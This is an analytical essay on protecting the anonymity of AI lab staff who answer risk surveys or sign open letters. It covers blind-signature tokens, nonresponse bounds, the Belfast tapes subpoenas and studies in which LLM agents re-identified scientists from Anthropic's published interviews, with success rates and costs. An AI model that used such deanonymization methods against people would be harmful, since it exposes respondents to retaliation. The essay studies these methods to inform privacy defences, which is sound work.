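AIWI checks in several ways that respondents are real. How it recruited someone gives a first indication. It also asks "trivial" questions that only an insider should be able to answer, looks for contradictory answers, and says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" and inconsistent navigation. But the same page advertises "no metadata collection".

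Taken literally, the two statements contradict each other. Perhaps the first refers to data about a person's device and network, and the second to how long they took and the order in which they viewed the pages. Survey software can record the second without the first. But times can identify people too. If a recruiter sends Dana the link at 2:02 pm and only one person starts the survey at 2:05, the recruiter can guess who it is. AIWI could avoid this by keeping only the total time, in broad bands, and discarding the time of day. It could still detect a program that finished the survey in nine seconds.

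The other checks have similar drawbacks. If AIWI gives each group of potential respondents its own link, a link shown to 500 people at a conference reveals little about who used it, but one passed among four colleagues narrows the respondent down to four people. Insider questions about a particular lab can reveal an employer that the respondent chose not to name. Former employees can also answer insider questions, since they know the same trivia.

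AIWI said it would publish a report, but no results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. When they do, the number of forms AIWI discarded, and its reasons for discarding them, will matter almost as much as the answers.

The results will also depend on who was willing to reply to an organisation that supports whistleblowers. The Information reported that some AI companies supported AIWI at first but that the reaction wasn't entirely friendly, so AIWI can't count on employers to circulate its survey. Staff with something to report are probably more likely to take part. As a sensible precaution against exaggeration, AIWI tells respondents that it doesn't rank companies, so they have nothing to gain by making an employer look better or worse. But AIWI also campaigns for stronger legal protections, and a respondent who wants those laws has a reason to make the obstacles sound worse.

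### Two letters with unnamed signers

Organisers of open letters need stricter checks, because a journalist who got a fake name onto the list could discredit the whole letter. The obvious check is to send a code to the signer's work email address, but the employer runs that mailbox and may notice the message. A May 2026 proposal, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, calls this an unsolved problem and concludes there is probably no "zero-risk way to authenticate a work email address".

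In "We Will Not Be Divided", published in February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of AI. Signers could stay unnamed, and the organisers promised to delete their identities within 24 hours of verifying them. The deadline limits how long anyone can steal the list or demand it through a court, but the identities are still exposed until they are deleted. The email provider and the company hosting the sign-up form may also keep copies, and signers can't check that every copy was deleted.

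Deleting the record of who signed also leaves the organisers unable to tell whether someone signs twice. They could keep a hash of each email address, a scrambled version that nobody can directly unscramble, and compare new signers' hashes with the stored ones. But anyone who obtained the hashes and had a staff directory could hash every address in it and look for matches, unless the organisers mixed in a secret key, which they would then have to protect.

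The May proposal would require a much longer promise of confidentiality. Researchers would pledge to stop work on AI capabilities for some months if enough of their peers at every leading lab did the same. A website would publish the number of pledges at each lab, with the labs' names disguised, and would reveal the signers' names only if the pledge took effect. The custodian might therefore have to keep the list of signers secret for years.

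*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, makes the milder request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, if that becomes necessary. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), saved a copy of the list of signers on 28 July, when there were 1,134. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 appeared as "Anonymous" with their employer's name. Anthropic had 533 signers, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62, and the other 18 came from elsewhere. By September the total was 1,386.

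The February letter's organisers published a deadline for deleting the names of unnamed signers, but the organisers of this statement do not seem to have done so. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. If either holds the names, the unnamed signers have confidentiality rather than anonymity, and it is unclear how long they will need it. Showing employers also makes some unnamed signers easier to identify than others. "Anonymous, Google" could be any of a great many people, but the same label at a start-up with thirty employees would leave few candidates.

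Surprisingly, 24% of signers stayed unnamed, even though this was about as safe as a public statement on AI risk can be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's statement that the world may one day need to pace AI development. In 2024, four of the five current employees who signed the "right to warn" letter, which criticised the companies, withheld their names. Support from managers does seem to make more people willing to be named, though five people are too few for a real comparison.

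Some of the 267 may have had reasons unrelated to their employer, such as keeping their names out of search results. Others may have more to lose than their colleagues. According to the May proposal, workers on H-1B visas, which tie them to an employer, have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their job.

### What a signature leaves out

Robert O'Callahan, a software engineer at Google, signed by name. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (O'Callahan, 2026), he gives his reason as simply "I agree with the statement" and says he believes that everyone he knows who signed was sincere. There is no good reason to doubt him, but people can sincerely agree with the same one-sentence request while disagreeing about almost everything else.

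The Decoder collected examples from the signers' comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take and hopes they won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. Leo Gao of OpenAI, however, writes on the *Pacing the Frontier* site that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Jacob Coxon also signed by name, and resigned from Anthropic that September. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), a policy specialist who had talked to many signers says they do not want a pause.

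The letter shows that at least 1,386 people were willing to support a particular text. We can't tell from it what the others think, because we can't distinguish those who disagreed from those who were afraid or never saw the letter. In a survey, each person could give a probability of catastrophe, say what evidence would change it, and say whether they would support a slowdown now. The results would also include people who think the worry is overblown.

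At a company whose chief executive has signed the letter, employees who disagree with it may need confidentiality most. In July, 47% of the signers were from Anthropic. Many of its staff no doubt share Amodei's views, since they chose to work for him, but a junior employee who thought the letter was foolish would have had a reason to sign it anyway or keep quiet. A survey of Anthropic that protected only alarming answers would miss that employee's real opinion.

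### One untraceable token each

Participants in both the letters and AIWI's survey must trust a custodian, either to delete their names or not to work out who they are. Cryptography can remove some of the need for this trust. In the early 1980s the cryptographer David Chaum described the blind signature, a way to sign a message without seeing it. He intended it for untraceable electronic payments, but it also works for surveys.

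Suppose Dana writes a random number on a slip and seals it in an envelope lined with carbon paper. A registrar checks that she works at the lab, crosses her name off a list and signs the outside of the envelope, and the carbon copies the signature onto the slip. Dana later takes the slip out and submits it with her answers. The survey organiser can see that the registrar signed the slip, but the registrar never saw the number and can't connect it with Dana.

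The digital version uses arithmetic instead of an envelope. The registrar publishes two numbers, here 55 and 3, and keeps a third secret, here 27. Every result is the remainder after division by 55, so raising a number to the power 27 undoes cubing it. A real system would use numbers hundreds of digits long so that nobody could work out the secret one.

1. Dana's phone picks a random token and computes a short fingerprint of it, say 13.
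2. The phone picks a secret disguise, say 2, and multiplies 13 by 2³. That gives 104, which leaves a remainder of 49. Dana sends the 49 to the registrar with proof that she works at the lab.
3. The registrar checks the proof, makes sure she hasn't already had a token, and raises 49 to the power 27. The remainder is 14, which goes back to Dana.
4. Dana divides 14 by her disguise and gets 7, which is the registrar's signature on 13.
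5. Some days later she submits her answers together with the token and the 7. The survey site cubes 7 to get 343, which leaves a remainder of 13. This matches the token's fingerprint, so the site accepts the form and marks the token as used.

In general, if the fingerprint is *h*, the disguise is *r* and the published numbers are *n* and *e*, Dana sends *h* × *rᵉ*. The registrar raises this to the secret power *d*, which gives *hᵈ* × *r*. Dana can then divide out *r*, leaving *hᵈ*. Every step uses remainders after division by *n*.

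The registrar has 49 and 14 on file next to Dana's name, and the survey site has 13 and 7. Even if they pooled their records, they couldn't match them up, because every valid token fits Dana's records equally well. Suppose another respondent submits a token with fingerprint 8 and signature 2. That token could also be Dana's, because with a disguise of 7 she would have sent 8 × 7³, or 2,744, which also leaves a remainder of 49.

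Each employee gets one token and the site accepts it once, which prevents double voting. Outsiders can't forge the signature on a token, so they can't respond unless an employee gives or sells them one. Respondents could also use their token as a code to return for a second round of questions.

But blind signatures don't prevent Dana from being identified in other ways. If she collects a token at 2:02 and uses it at 2:05, the timing links her to her answers, so the organiser should issue all tokens in one week and open the survey in the next. The site also receives her network address unless she uses Tor or something like it. A token hides her only among the people who collected one, which is little protection if only four did. What she writes can also identify her, as happened to some of the scientists in Anthropic's published interviews.

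A dishonest registrar could also sign Dana's token with a key it used for nobody else, then recognise her form when it arrived. Participants can prevent this by checking that everyone has the same published key. The registrar could also issue tokens to invented employees, so it should publish the total issued for comparison with the number of staff.

Dana's phone is another weak point, because a token left on it could prove which answers were hers. Ethereum's IPTF, a group working on privacy for the Ethereum blockchain, argues that signer lists become dangerous because they never change and can serve as evidence years later. In its petition system, the signer's device overwrites the secret material behind each signature once the dispute period ends, so anyone who seizes the device afterwards can't reconstruct what its owner signed. Signers do the deleting themselves instead of trusting a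 letter's organisers to do it within 24 hours.

Dana still has to prove that she works at the lab. An outside registrar has to contact her work address or inspect her badge, and so learns that she took part, though not what she answered. A cooperating company could prevent this by issuing a token to every employee on the same day, because collecting one then wouldn't reveal who took part. The sealed cards suggested for Anthropic's survey achieve the same thing on paper, provided people can gather around the box. No AI lab appears to have tried either method.

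### What silence can hide

Even perfect verification of respondents would not reveal what the people who don't reply think. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, 200 answer a survey, and 60% of those, or 120 people, are worried about the next model. Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that the share of all staff who are worried lies between 12% (120 people, if none of the other 800 are worried) and 92% (920 people, if all of them are).

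That range is 80 percentage points wide because 80% of staff didn't reply. Collecting more answers from a larger company at the same response rate would not narrow it. The usual margin of error for 200 replies, about seven points either way, covers only chance variation in a random sample, and 200 volunteers aren't a random sample.

Hardly anyone would believe either extreme, but narrowing the range requires a defensible assumption. If the organiser is confident that between 20% and 60% of the silent staff are worried, the overall share is between 28% and 60%. The organiser could also choose 50 of the 800 silent staff at random and try hard to persuade them to reply. If 45 reply and 18 of them are worried, then between 18 and 23 of the 50 are worried, depending on the other five. The estimate for the whole lab is then between 41% and 49%, with a sampling error of about 11 points either way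 because 50 is a small sample. Those 45 replies improve the estimate far more than another 45 volunteers would.

An organiser can only do this if it knows who hasn't replied, and a completely anonymous survey hides that. The postcards that Murdoch and colleagues used with veterans would solve the problem, because they show who replied but not what they answered. A registrar's list of who has collected a token would nearly solve it too.

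### Surveys of AI researchers in general

The most cited reassuring figure about AI researchers is that only 3% name existential risk as their main worry. It comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), for which a University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started, but only 5.3% of those emailed finished.

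About 126 people, 3.4% of those who answered the question, named existential risk. The same arithmetic as before puts the share among everyone the team emailed between 0.1% and 96%. The extremes are absurd here too, but the range shows how heavily the 3% figure depends on the assumption that the 95,798 people who didn't reply resemble those who did. O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was some self-selection.

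The wording also matters, because a researcher who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% but expects to lose her job next year might well answer "jobs". The team also sorted the replies into about fifty categories and counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together with the 3.4%, these come to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell under more than one heading. The largest category, malicious use, had 10.6%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and that more people worried about controlling future AI.

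O'Donovan and colleagues had a good reason for asking an open question. They object that surveys asking for the probability of extinction leave no room for other ideas of risk. Such surveys can also drive people away. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to its 2023 survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined because many took the perspective of people who expect a catastrophe. Half of the participants put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. But only 2,778 people took part, about one in seven of those invited, so the share of all invited researchers who hold that view could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. If many sceptics reacted like Dietterich, the true share is lower than half.

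A more recent result appears to point towards greater concern. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the UCL survey two years earlier, 87% thought that AI's benefits equalled or outweighed its risks. Opinion may well have shifted as AI became more capable. But someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still want it to arrive more slowly, and "slowing or stopping" combines people who want a few more months of testing with people who want a ban. A reader would need to know the November survey's exact question, how many people it invited and how many of them work in industry before treating the two results as a trend. If one in ten replied, for example, and 55% of those favoured slowing or stopping,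 the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5.5% to 95.5%.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) credits the communications agency Movchan with the widely reported figure that 82% of AI workers have stayed silent about a concern in a meeting. The figure is usable only if Movchan discloses how it found and verified its respondents, how many people it invited, and exactly what it asked.

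Asking people directly about a specific danger also gets very different answers from asking for their one main worry. In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers from universities and labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Of these, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The interviews were about that subject, and 25 hand-picked people can't represent the field. But the format did let the interviewers find out that the researchers disagreed about how soon it might happen.

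Lab employees are scarce in the larger surveys. In the UCL sample, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23% worked in government or at companies of any kind. Karanam found that about the same share of respondents in industry and academia named existential risk, but "industry" includes a bank's data scientists as well as the people training the largest models. The team also drew its invitation list from papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024, so it could not have invited a researcher like Dana if she joined a lab straight from another field and the lab kept her work secret.

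## Scientists identified from Anthropic's published interviews

An interview can bring out the reasons behind an opinion, but those reasons often include details that identify the speaker. In December 2025 Anthropic published the transcripts of 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, after removing names and some other details, which let outsiders test how easily speakers could be identified. The interviews weren't about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic didn't recruit participants from AI labs, but nobody seems to have published a similar set of interviews with lab researchers.

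Anthropic recruited the participants through crowdworker platforms, which pay people for small online tasks (*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, 2025). A thousand came from the general workforce, 125 from creative jobs and 125 from the sciences. Claude conducted the 10- to 15-minute interviews and chose follow-up questions based on each person's answers. All participants consented to the release of their transcripts.

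### Six matches from 24 interviews

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had her first results within a day. She picked the scientists almost arbitrarily, because she is one herself, according to Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*. They were still a good choice, because Claude began by asking each scientist to describe a recent research project, from the initial idea to the final output, as she notes in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026). Anyone who answered fully had more or less summarised a paper that listed them as an author.

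Li first used a language model to pick out the 24 transcripts in which the scientist discussed specific published work, such as a paper or dissertation. For each transcript, an AI agent searched the web for publications that matched the description and rated its confidence in each candidate. Li withheld the finer details so that others couldn't easily copy the attack.

The agent rated its match "very high" for seven transcripts, and Li compared each with the publication herself. She accepted six, in which the interview and the publication agreed on details such as the method, the timeline and the make-up of the team. The seventh scientist had probably described a paper still under review, and the agent had instead found earlier papers by an overlapping group of authors. Li counted this as a failure but expects that someone could identify the scientist once the paper comes out.

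Li therefore linked six of the 24 interviews (25%), or about 5% of all 125, to particular publications. A correct match to a paper with several authors doesn't show which of them was interviewed, but some of the six matches were theses or dissertations, which have only one author. None of the scientists confirmed a match, so the evidence is the number of unusual details the interview and publication share.

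Each attempt to identify a participant took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Some participants had a lot to lose from being identified, because they had admitted doubts about their own technical skills, criticised collaborators, or described uses of AI that might break a journal's or an employer's rules. Several had revealed their project gradually as they answered Claude's follow-up questions, since an interviewer who is good at getting people to explain themselves also draws out details that identify them.

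### Nine people, and three ways to count them

A month later, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried a different attack on the same interviews. They chose the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, summarised each one in a profile, and had an agent search the web for the person. The agent named 11 people. When the team checked the names by hand, two conflicted with the transcript, which left nine. For the other 22 scientists, the agent refused or didn't name anyone.

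The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who talked about past research, and nine of the names were probably right. That is 82% of the names and 27% of the 33 scientists. It is also 7% of all 125 scientists, which is the minimum average risk they took by agreeing to publication, since the team never tried to identify the other 92.

The last figure is the agent's precision, the share of the names it gives that are correct. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom it names correctly. An agent that gives a name only when it is nearly certain will have high precision and low recall. Nobody can calculate recall for the interviews, because nobody knows how many of the 33 scientists have left enough traces online to be identified.

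To measure both, Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They first removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 users, a recall of 67%, and gave 25 wrong names, so its precision was 90%. In a separate test, the team matched 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Recall was 54% at 90% precision and 45% at 99% precision. An older technique that compares fixed attributes, such as employers and cities, had a recall of 0.1%.

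People who link to their own LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, so recall would be lower for more careful people. Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should change less for them, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often about careful people.

The largest count comes from *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), which applied Li's attack to all 1,250 interviews and traced 53 of them, or 4%, to a specific person or a small group such as a paper's coauthors. Newer models have since surpassed those used in all three studies, so the numbers would probably be higher today.

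### Anthropic's reply

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after it released the interviews. She suggested that it take them down, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the removal of details as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". As of 8 January 2026, its only further action had been to edit the dataset's description to make clear that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts.

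Anthropic is right that the participants agreed to publication. But at the start of the interviews with the general workforce, Claude told people that anything they shared "won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic kept that promise literally, since it attributed nothing to anyone. A participant could easily have understood it to mean that nobody else would be able to attribute their comments to them either. Likewise, an organiser who tells lab staff "we won't attribute your comments" is promising only what the organiser will do.

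Anthropic handled its next interviews differently. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users, and Anthropic published categories and selected quotations that staff had checked for identifying details. Anthropic's terms for sessions since 23 March 2026 still allow it to publish de-identified responses or share them with outside researchers and journalists, in line with choices participants make during the interview. It is unclear whether Li's findings influenced these changes.

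### Why removing names isn't enough

An ecologist might tell an interviewer that she counts puffin burrows from drone photographs, which perhaps thirty people in the world do. If she adds that she trained her own image classifier, only six people fit the description, and only two of them are finishing a doctorate, as she is. Of those two, only she thinks her field relies too much on aerial surveys, so a reader could identify her from the interview.

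Her project, method, seniority and opinion are quasi-identifiers, details that can identify someone in combination but not alone. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and sex together are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Lermen and colleagues tested how much additional details help identify someone by splitting each Reddit user's comments about films into two sets and trying to match the sets. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

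The standard protection for tables of data is *k*-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in the table to fit at least *k* people. Suppose a lab surveys all of its 400 researchers and publishes the answers with each person's team, seniority and office. With 8 teams, 3 levels of seniority and 4 offices, there are 96 possible combinations and an average of about four people in each, which is too few for *k* = 5. Even if people were distributed at random, about six combinations would fit exactly one person, one or two would fit nobody, and more than half would fit fewer than five people.

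Staff in real labs are spread less evenly than that. A team of 50 might have five senior leads, with three at the main office and one at each of two others. Anyone with a staff list can identify the last two from their team, seniority and office.

Leaving out the office reduces the table to 24 cells of about 17 people each and puts the team's five leads in one cell, which satisfies *k* = 5. But if all five put the risk above 20%, readers learn that each lead's estimate is above 20% without having to match answers to people.

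There is no equivalent fix for free text, because *k*-anonymity needs a fixed list of columns. Suppose Dana writes that a safeguard misses requests that mix two languages. Her comment adds an unplanned column, which might be headed "has seen the mixed-language test". If only three people have seen that test, she is one of three possible authors, however large the lab is.

### When the reader is a colleague

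All of these attacks came from strangers searching the public web. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people can work out which of their colleagues wrote a survey comment, or whether a model can do so using internal messages and documents. There are good reasons to expect that identification would be easier in both cases.

A stranger usually can't tell whether the author is on the list of candidates at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how much this matters:

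precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

*π* is the share of authors who are on the list. The agent names a share *T* of these authors correctly and a share *W* wrongly. It also names somebody for a share *F* of the authors who aren't on the list. Suppose *T* is 50%, and *W* and *F* are both 5%. If one author in ten is on the list, the precision is 50%. If every author is on it, as when a manager with a complete staff list reads a staff survey, the precision is 91%.

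Having a short list of candidates probably helps a lab identify a participant only modestly. In the LinkedIn test, cutting the number of accounts from 89,000 to 1,000 raised recall from 55% to 68%. What colleagues already know probably matters more. If a researcher writes that she puts the risk at 30% and thinks her company relies too much on one kind of monitoring, anyone who has heard her say so can recognise her without a search.

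They may also recognise her style. *Git Blame Who?* (2017) tested whether an employer could tell which of its staff had written anonymous code. Its method picked the right programmer out of 106 with up to 99% accuracy when it had several samples from the same author, and out of 15 nearly 70% of the time when it had only one. Those results are for code, but *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) found that language models could detect signs of authorship in short scientific texts, even among experts in closely related fields, where human reviewers could not do so reliably.

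The journalist Kelsey Piper tried this on herself in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Claude Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of 125 words she had never published. When she gave it messages from a friend who has little writing online, it wrongly guessed two other people, but both were close friends of the person who wrote them and used the same chat channel. This was an informal test by someone with a great deal of published writing, but it suggests that people who work together pick up each other's writing habits, so a model might wrongly attribute Dana's comment to a colleague.

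An innocent colleague could suffer for that, because people could leave someone out of a meeting based on matches with less than 90% precision. Trying would also be cheap. Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 on each profile, so at the same prices a company could process every comment from a 400-person survey for at most $1,600.

### What each defence costs

The simplest defence is to ask only closed questions. If Dana ticks "over 20%" and gives no details about herself, there is very little to trace. But one colleague may have ticked that box because she saw a safeguard fail, and another because he has been pessimistic about AI for years, and the company should respond to them differently. The organiser can add a list of reasons to tick, but the most valuable answer might be about a problem that nobody has thought to list.

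A third party could instead paraphrase the comments. Paraphrasing can hide an author's style, which *I Am No One* (2026) breaks down into sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. Hiding what the author knows is harder. Li, Wen and Li altered their 53 traceable interviews in several ways and then had three AI models try to identify the speakers again. They also measured how much useful content survived by checking whether a reader could still connect facts about a speaker with what that person had said.

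| Treatment | Still identifiable, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Software that removes names, dates and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions on what to change and keep | 23–33 | 97% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight standard attributes, such as age and occupation | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA, which also looks for details peculiar to each speaker | 0–7 | 72–76% |
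| Replacing words at random, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

Asking a chatbot to anonymise a comment is evidently not enough, and more careful instructions left more people identifiable. Li and colleagues' method, AURA, does much better. It uses a model with web search to find phrases that could identify the speaker and replaces them with vaguer ones. In the example they give the model, someone who "uses Claude to write menus for wedding catering events" becomes someone who uses AI for professional writing in their field.

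Losing that detail matters little in a study of how people use AI, but it could matter a lot in a risk survey. "A safeguard fails on requests that mix two languages" would become "a safeguard fails in some cases", which is too vague for an engineer to fix. AURA's results also apply to attackers who search the web. To protect Dana from her colleagues, the custodian would have to know which details are distinctive inside the lab, so it would need access to some of the lab's internal documents.

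Coding means sorting comments into themes and publishing only the themes and how many people raised each one. Anthropic tested this approach in a 2026 pilot, in which three outside research groups each received categories and counts from roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude but never saw the text. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London then tried for two weeks to identify users from the results and failed.

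A lab survey probably wouldn't protect anonymity as well. Anthropic assumed an outside attacker with only public information, and it dropped any category with too few users. In a survey of sixteen people, a minimum group size would remove most themes, including any concern that only one person raised.

Coding can also misrepresent people. Anthropic warns that if Claude has to identify a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor, so the results overstate how often things go wrong. If a company had a model sort staff comments by "main worry" without "none" as an option, the model would assign a worry even to someone who had written that everything was fine. Anthropic adds that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. In a staff survey, respondents could use their first-round login code to check how the custodian had classified their comments.

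Delaying publication gives people time to change jobs or sell their shares, but it doesn't by itself make the text safer, and the results come too late to influence the release of the model they concern. Li expects the risk to her scientists to grow as they publish more papers and AI models improve.

The remaining option is to restrict who reads the comments. An outside custodian could read them in full, ask respondents follow-up questions through their codes, and report its conclusions to the board. This preserves the reasoning, at least for the custodian. But it is slow, as Anthropic found with its pilot, and the custodian needs enough technical knowledge to tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. Dana's colleagues are best placed to fix the safeguard she describes, but they are also the most likely to recognise her.

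A partial solution is to separate the reasons from the numbers, though nobody seems to have tried this on AI researchers. The custodian would pass Dana's description of the flaw to the safety team and add her 30% only to the company-wide figures. A colleague who recognised the description would learn that Dana knows about the flaw, which they may well have known already, but not how dangerous she thinks the model is. The drawback is that the safety team couldn't tell whether the person who found the flaw puts the risk at 1% or 30%.

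## The Belfast interviews and the legal limits of a promise

An outside custodian can keep Dana's comments from her colleagues, but not from a court. No court is known to have ordered the disclosure of responses to a confidential survey of AI researchers. The best-documented failure of a confidentiality promise involves former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland, who had much more to fear than AI researchers do.

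In 2001 Boston College, a university in Massachusetts, began paying for the Belfast Project, a collection of recorded interviews with people who had taken part in the Troubles, the conflict over whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom. The journalist Ed Moloney directed the project. Anthony McIntyre, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), interviewed 26 people from the republican side. The collection also includes interviews with 14 members of Protestant paramilitary groups and one person from law enforcement.

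The project labelled the tapes with codes instead of names, and only Moloney and the college's librarian, Robert O'Neill, were to have access to the key to the codes. O'Neill (2011), in *Affidavit of Robert K. O'Neill*, said the college kept the tapes in a library strongroom with cameras, a keypad and a key that staff had to sign out. These precautions made theft harder but did not protect the tapes from a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence.

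### Two versions of the promise

Moloney's contract with the college required him to guarantee the interviewees' conditions "to the extent American law allows". The form the interviewees signed left those words out. It restricted access to the tapes until the interviewee's death and added that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me".

No lawyer seems to have advised on the form, although the Society of American Archivists concluded that the researchers had promised more than the college's lawyers advised (Times Higher Education, *Oral history*, 2014). Before the project began, O'Neill warned Moloney that he couldn't guarantee the college would be able to refuse a court order, and said he had not yet asked counsel. In *Belfast Project aftermath* (2014), Moloney wrote that he and McIntyre drafted the form and suggested that the college's attorney check it, and that O'Neill assured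 him this would happen. O'Neill admitted years later that he had never asked, telling a reporter, "In retrospect, that was my mistake" (quoted on Moloney's blog, The Broken Elbow, in *Boston College Subpoenas*, 2014).

The lawyer who writes the blog Letters Blogatory was unimpressed by this defence. In *Belfast Project* (2014), he argued that the researchers and the interviewees should both have hired their own lawyers. Moloney replied in the comments that he had been dealing with a famous college that had its own law school. Both have a point, but the interviewees had the most to lose and the least reason to know that anything needed checking.

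If the form had stated the legal limits of confidentiality, the college might have had no archive. Moloney says that neither he nor any participant would have gone ahead on those terms, and O'Neill swore that paramilitaries would probably have refused without the assurances. A lab that tells its staff "we will protect your answers unless a court orders otherwise" should likewise expect some of them to decline, but those who reply will know what they are risking.

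### What the courts ordered

In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with two men who had since died. News reports also revealed that Dolours Price, who was still alive, had admitted to a role in several IRA killings and had given interviews to a Boston-area university. One of the victims was Jean McConville, a mother of ten whom the IRA abducted and murdered in 1972. British authorities asked the United States for help under a treaty, and the college received subpoenas in May and August 2011.

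The college handed over the tapes of Brendan Hughes, one of the dead men, and fought to withhold the rest. Moloney and McIntyre brought their own case and lost. Chief Judge Lynch (2012), in *In re Request from the United Kingdom*, relied on *Branzburg v. Hayes*, a 1972 decision in which the Supreme Court held that reporters must answer a grand jury's questions about crimes even if they have promised a source confidentiality. She reasoned that if reporters have no right to refuse, academics don't either. The researchers warned that people would stop talking to them, but the Supreme Court had already decided in *Branzburg* that the public interest in solving crimes outweighed that risk. Lynch added that the result would have been the same had the interviewees known the limits of the promise.

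The college did better with its own appeal over the August subpoena. In a second ruling under the same title, Judge Torruella (2013) rejected the government's argument that courts could not review such a request for relevance. The trial judge had ordered the release of 85 interviews with eight people. The appeal judges read them and cut the number to 11 interviews with seven people, because the others contained nothing relevant to McConville's death. One man, known as Z, had given 42 interviews, of which two were relevant. The trial judge had also ordered the release of an irrelevant interview with someone known as P, after the college put another person's code on the interview's cover.

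A custodian with the money and will to fight in court can protect many interviews. The appeal kept 74 interviews out of police hands, but the college could not choose which ones, and it lost those that mattered most to the people who gave them.

### What happened to the interviewees and the archive

Police in Northern Ireland used the material in 2014 to arrest Gerry Adams, the leader of the republican party Sinn Féin. They questioned him for four days and released him without charge. He denied any involvement.

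They also concluded that Z was Ivor Bell, a veteran republican, and prosecutors charged him with soliciting McConville's murder. Judge O'Hara (2019), in *R v Ivor Bell*, listed the evidence that made it possible to identify him without the key: an expert thought the voice was probably Bell's; Z's divorce, arrest and time in prison matched Bell's; both had a brother called Billy; and Z several times referred to himself as "Ivor".

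By then Bell was 82, had dementia and was unfit to stand trial, so a jury was to decide only whether he had committed the alleged acts. O'Hara refused to let it rely on the tapes. Bell believed that nobody would hear them until he was dead, which might have made him feel free to tell the truth but left him just as free to lie, exaggerate or settle old scores. The court found him not guilty, as reported in The Irish Times' *Boston tapes project is sharply criticised by judge in Ivor Bell case*.

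O'Hara's remark about freedom to lie only weakly supports the worry that confidentiality can encourage exaggeration in a risk survey, because he also found that McIntyre was biased against Adams and had steered Bell. The committee that should have supervised the interviews was never set up. A neutral interviewer might have made the same promise and obtained more reliable answers.

After that ruling, Winston Rea, a loyalist, was the only person still facing charges over the tapes, according to The Irish News' *Flaws in Boston project highlighted in unique trial* (2019). McIntyre had also recorded his own memories for the project, which police learned from his interview with the BBC. He fought their request for the recordings in court from 2018. In April 2024, thirteen years after the first subpoena, the recordings were due to go to the police, according to ITV News' *Anthony McIntyre Boston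 College interviews on IRA activity to be handed over* (2024).

In 2014 the college offered to return the tapes to anyone who asked and to keep no copies, according to WBUR's *Boston College Offers To Return Belfast Tapes* (2014). Historians therefore lost access to every tape it returned. James King, who studied the case, warned of "silenced or uncreated records" in Library Journal's *Boston College Oral History Project Faces Ongoing Legal Issues* and doubted that many people would risk contributing to future projects on the conflict.

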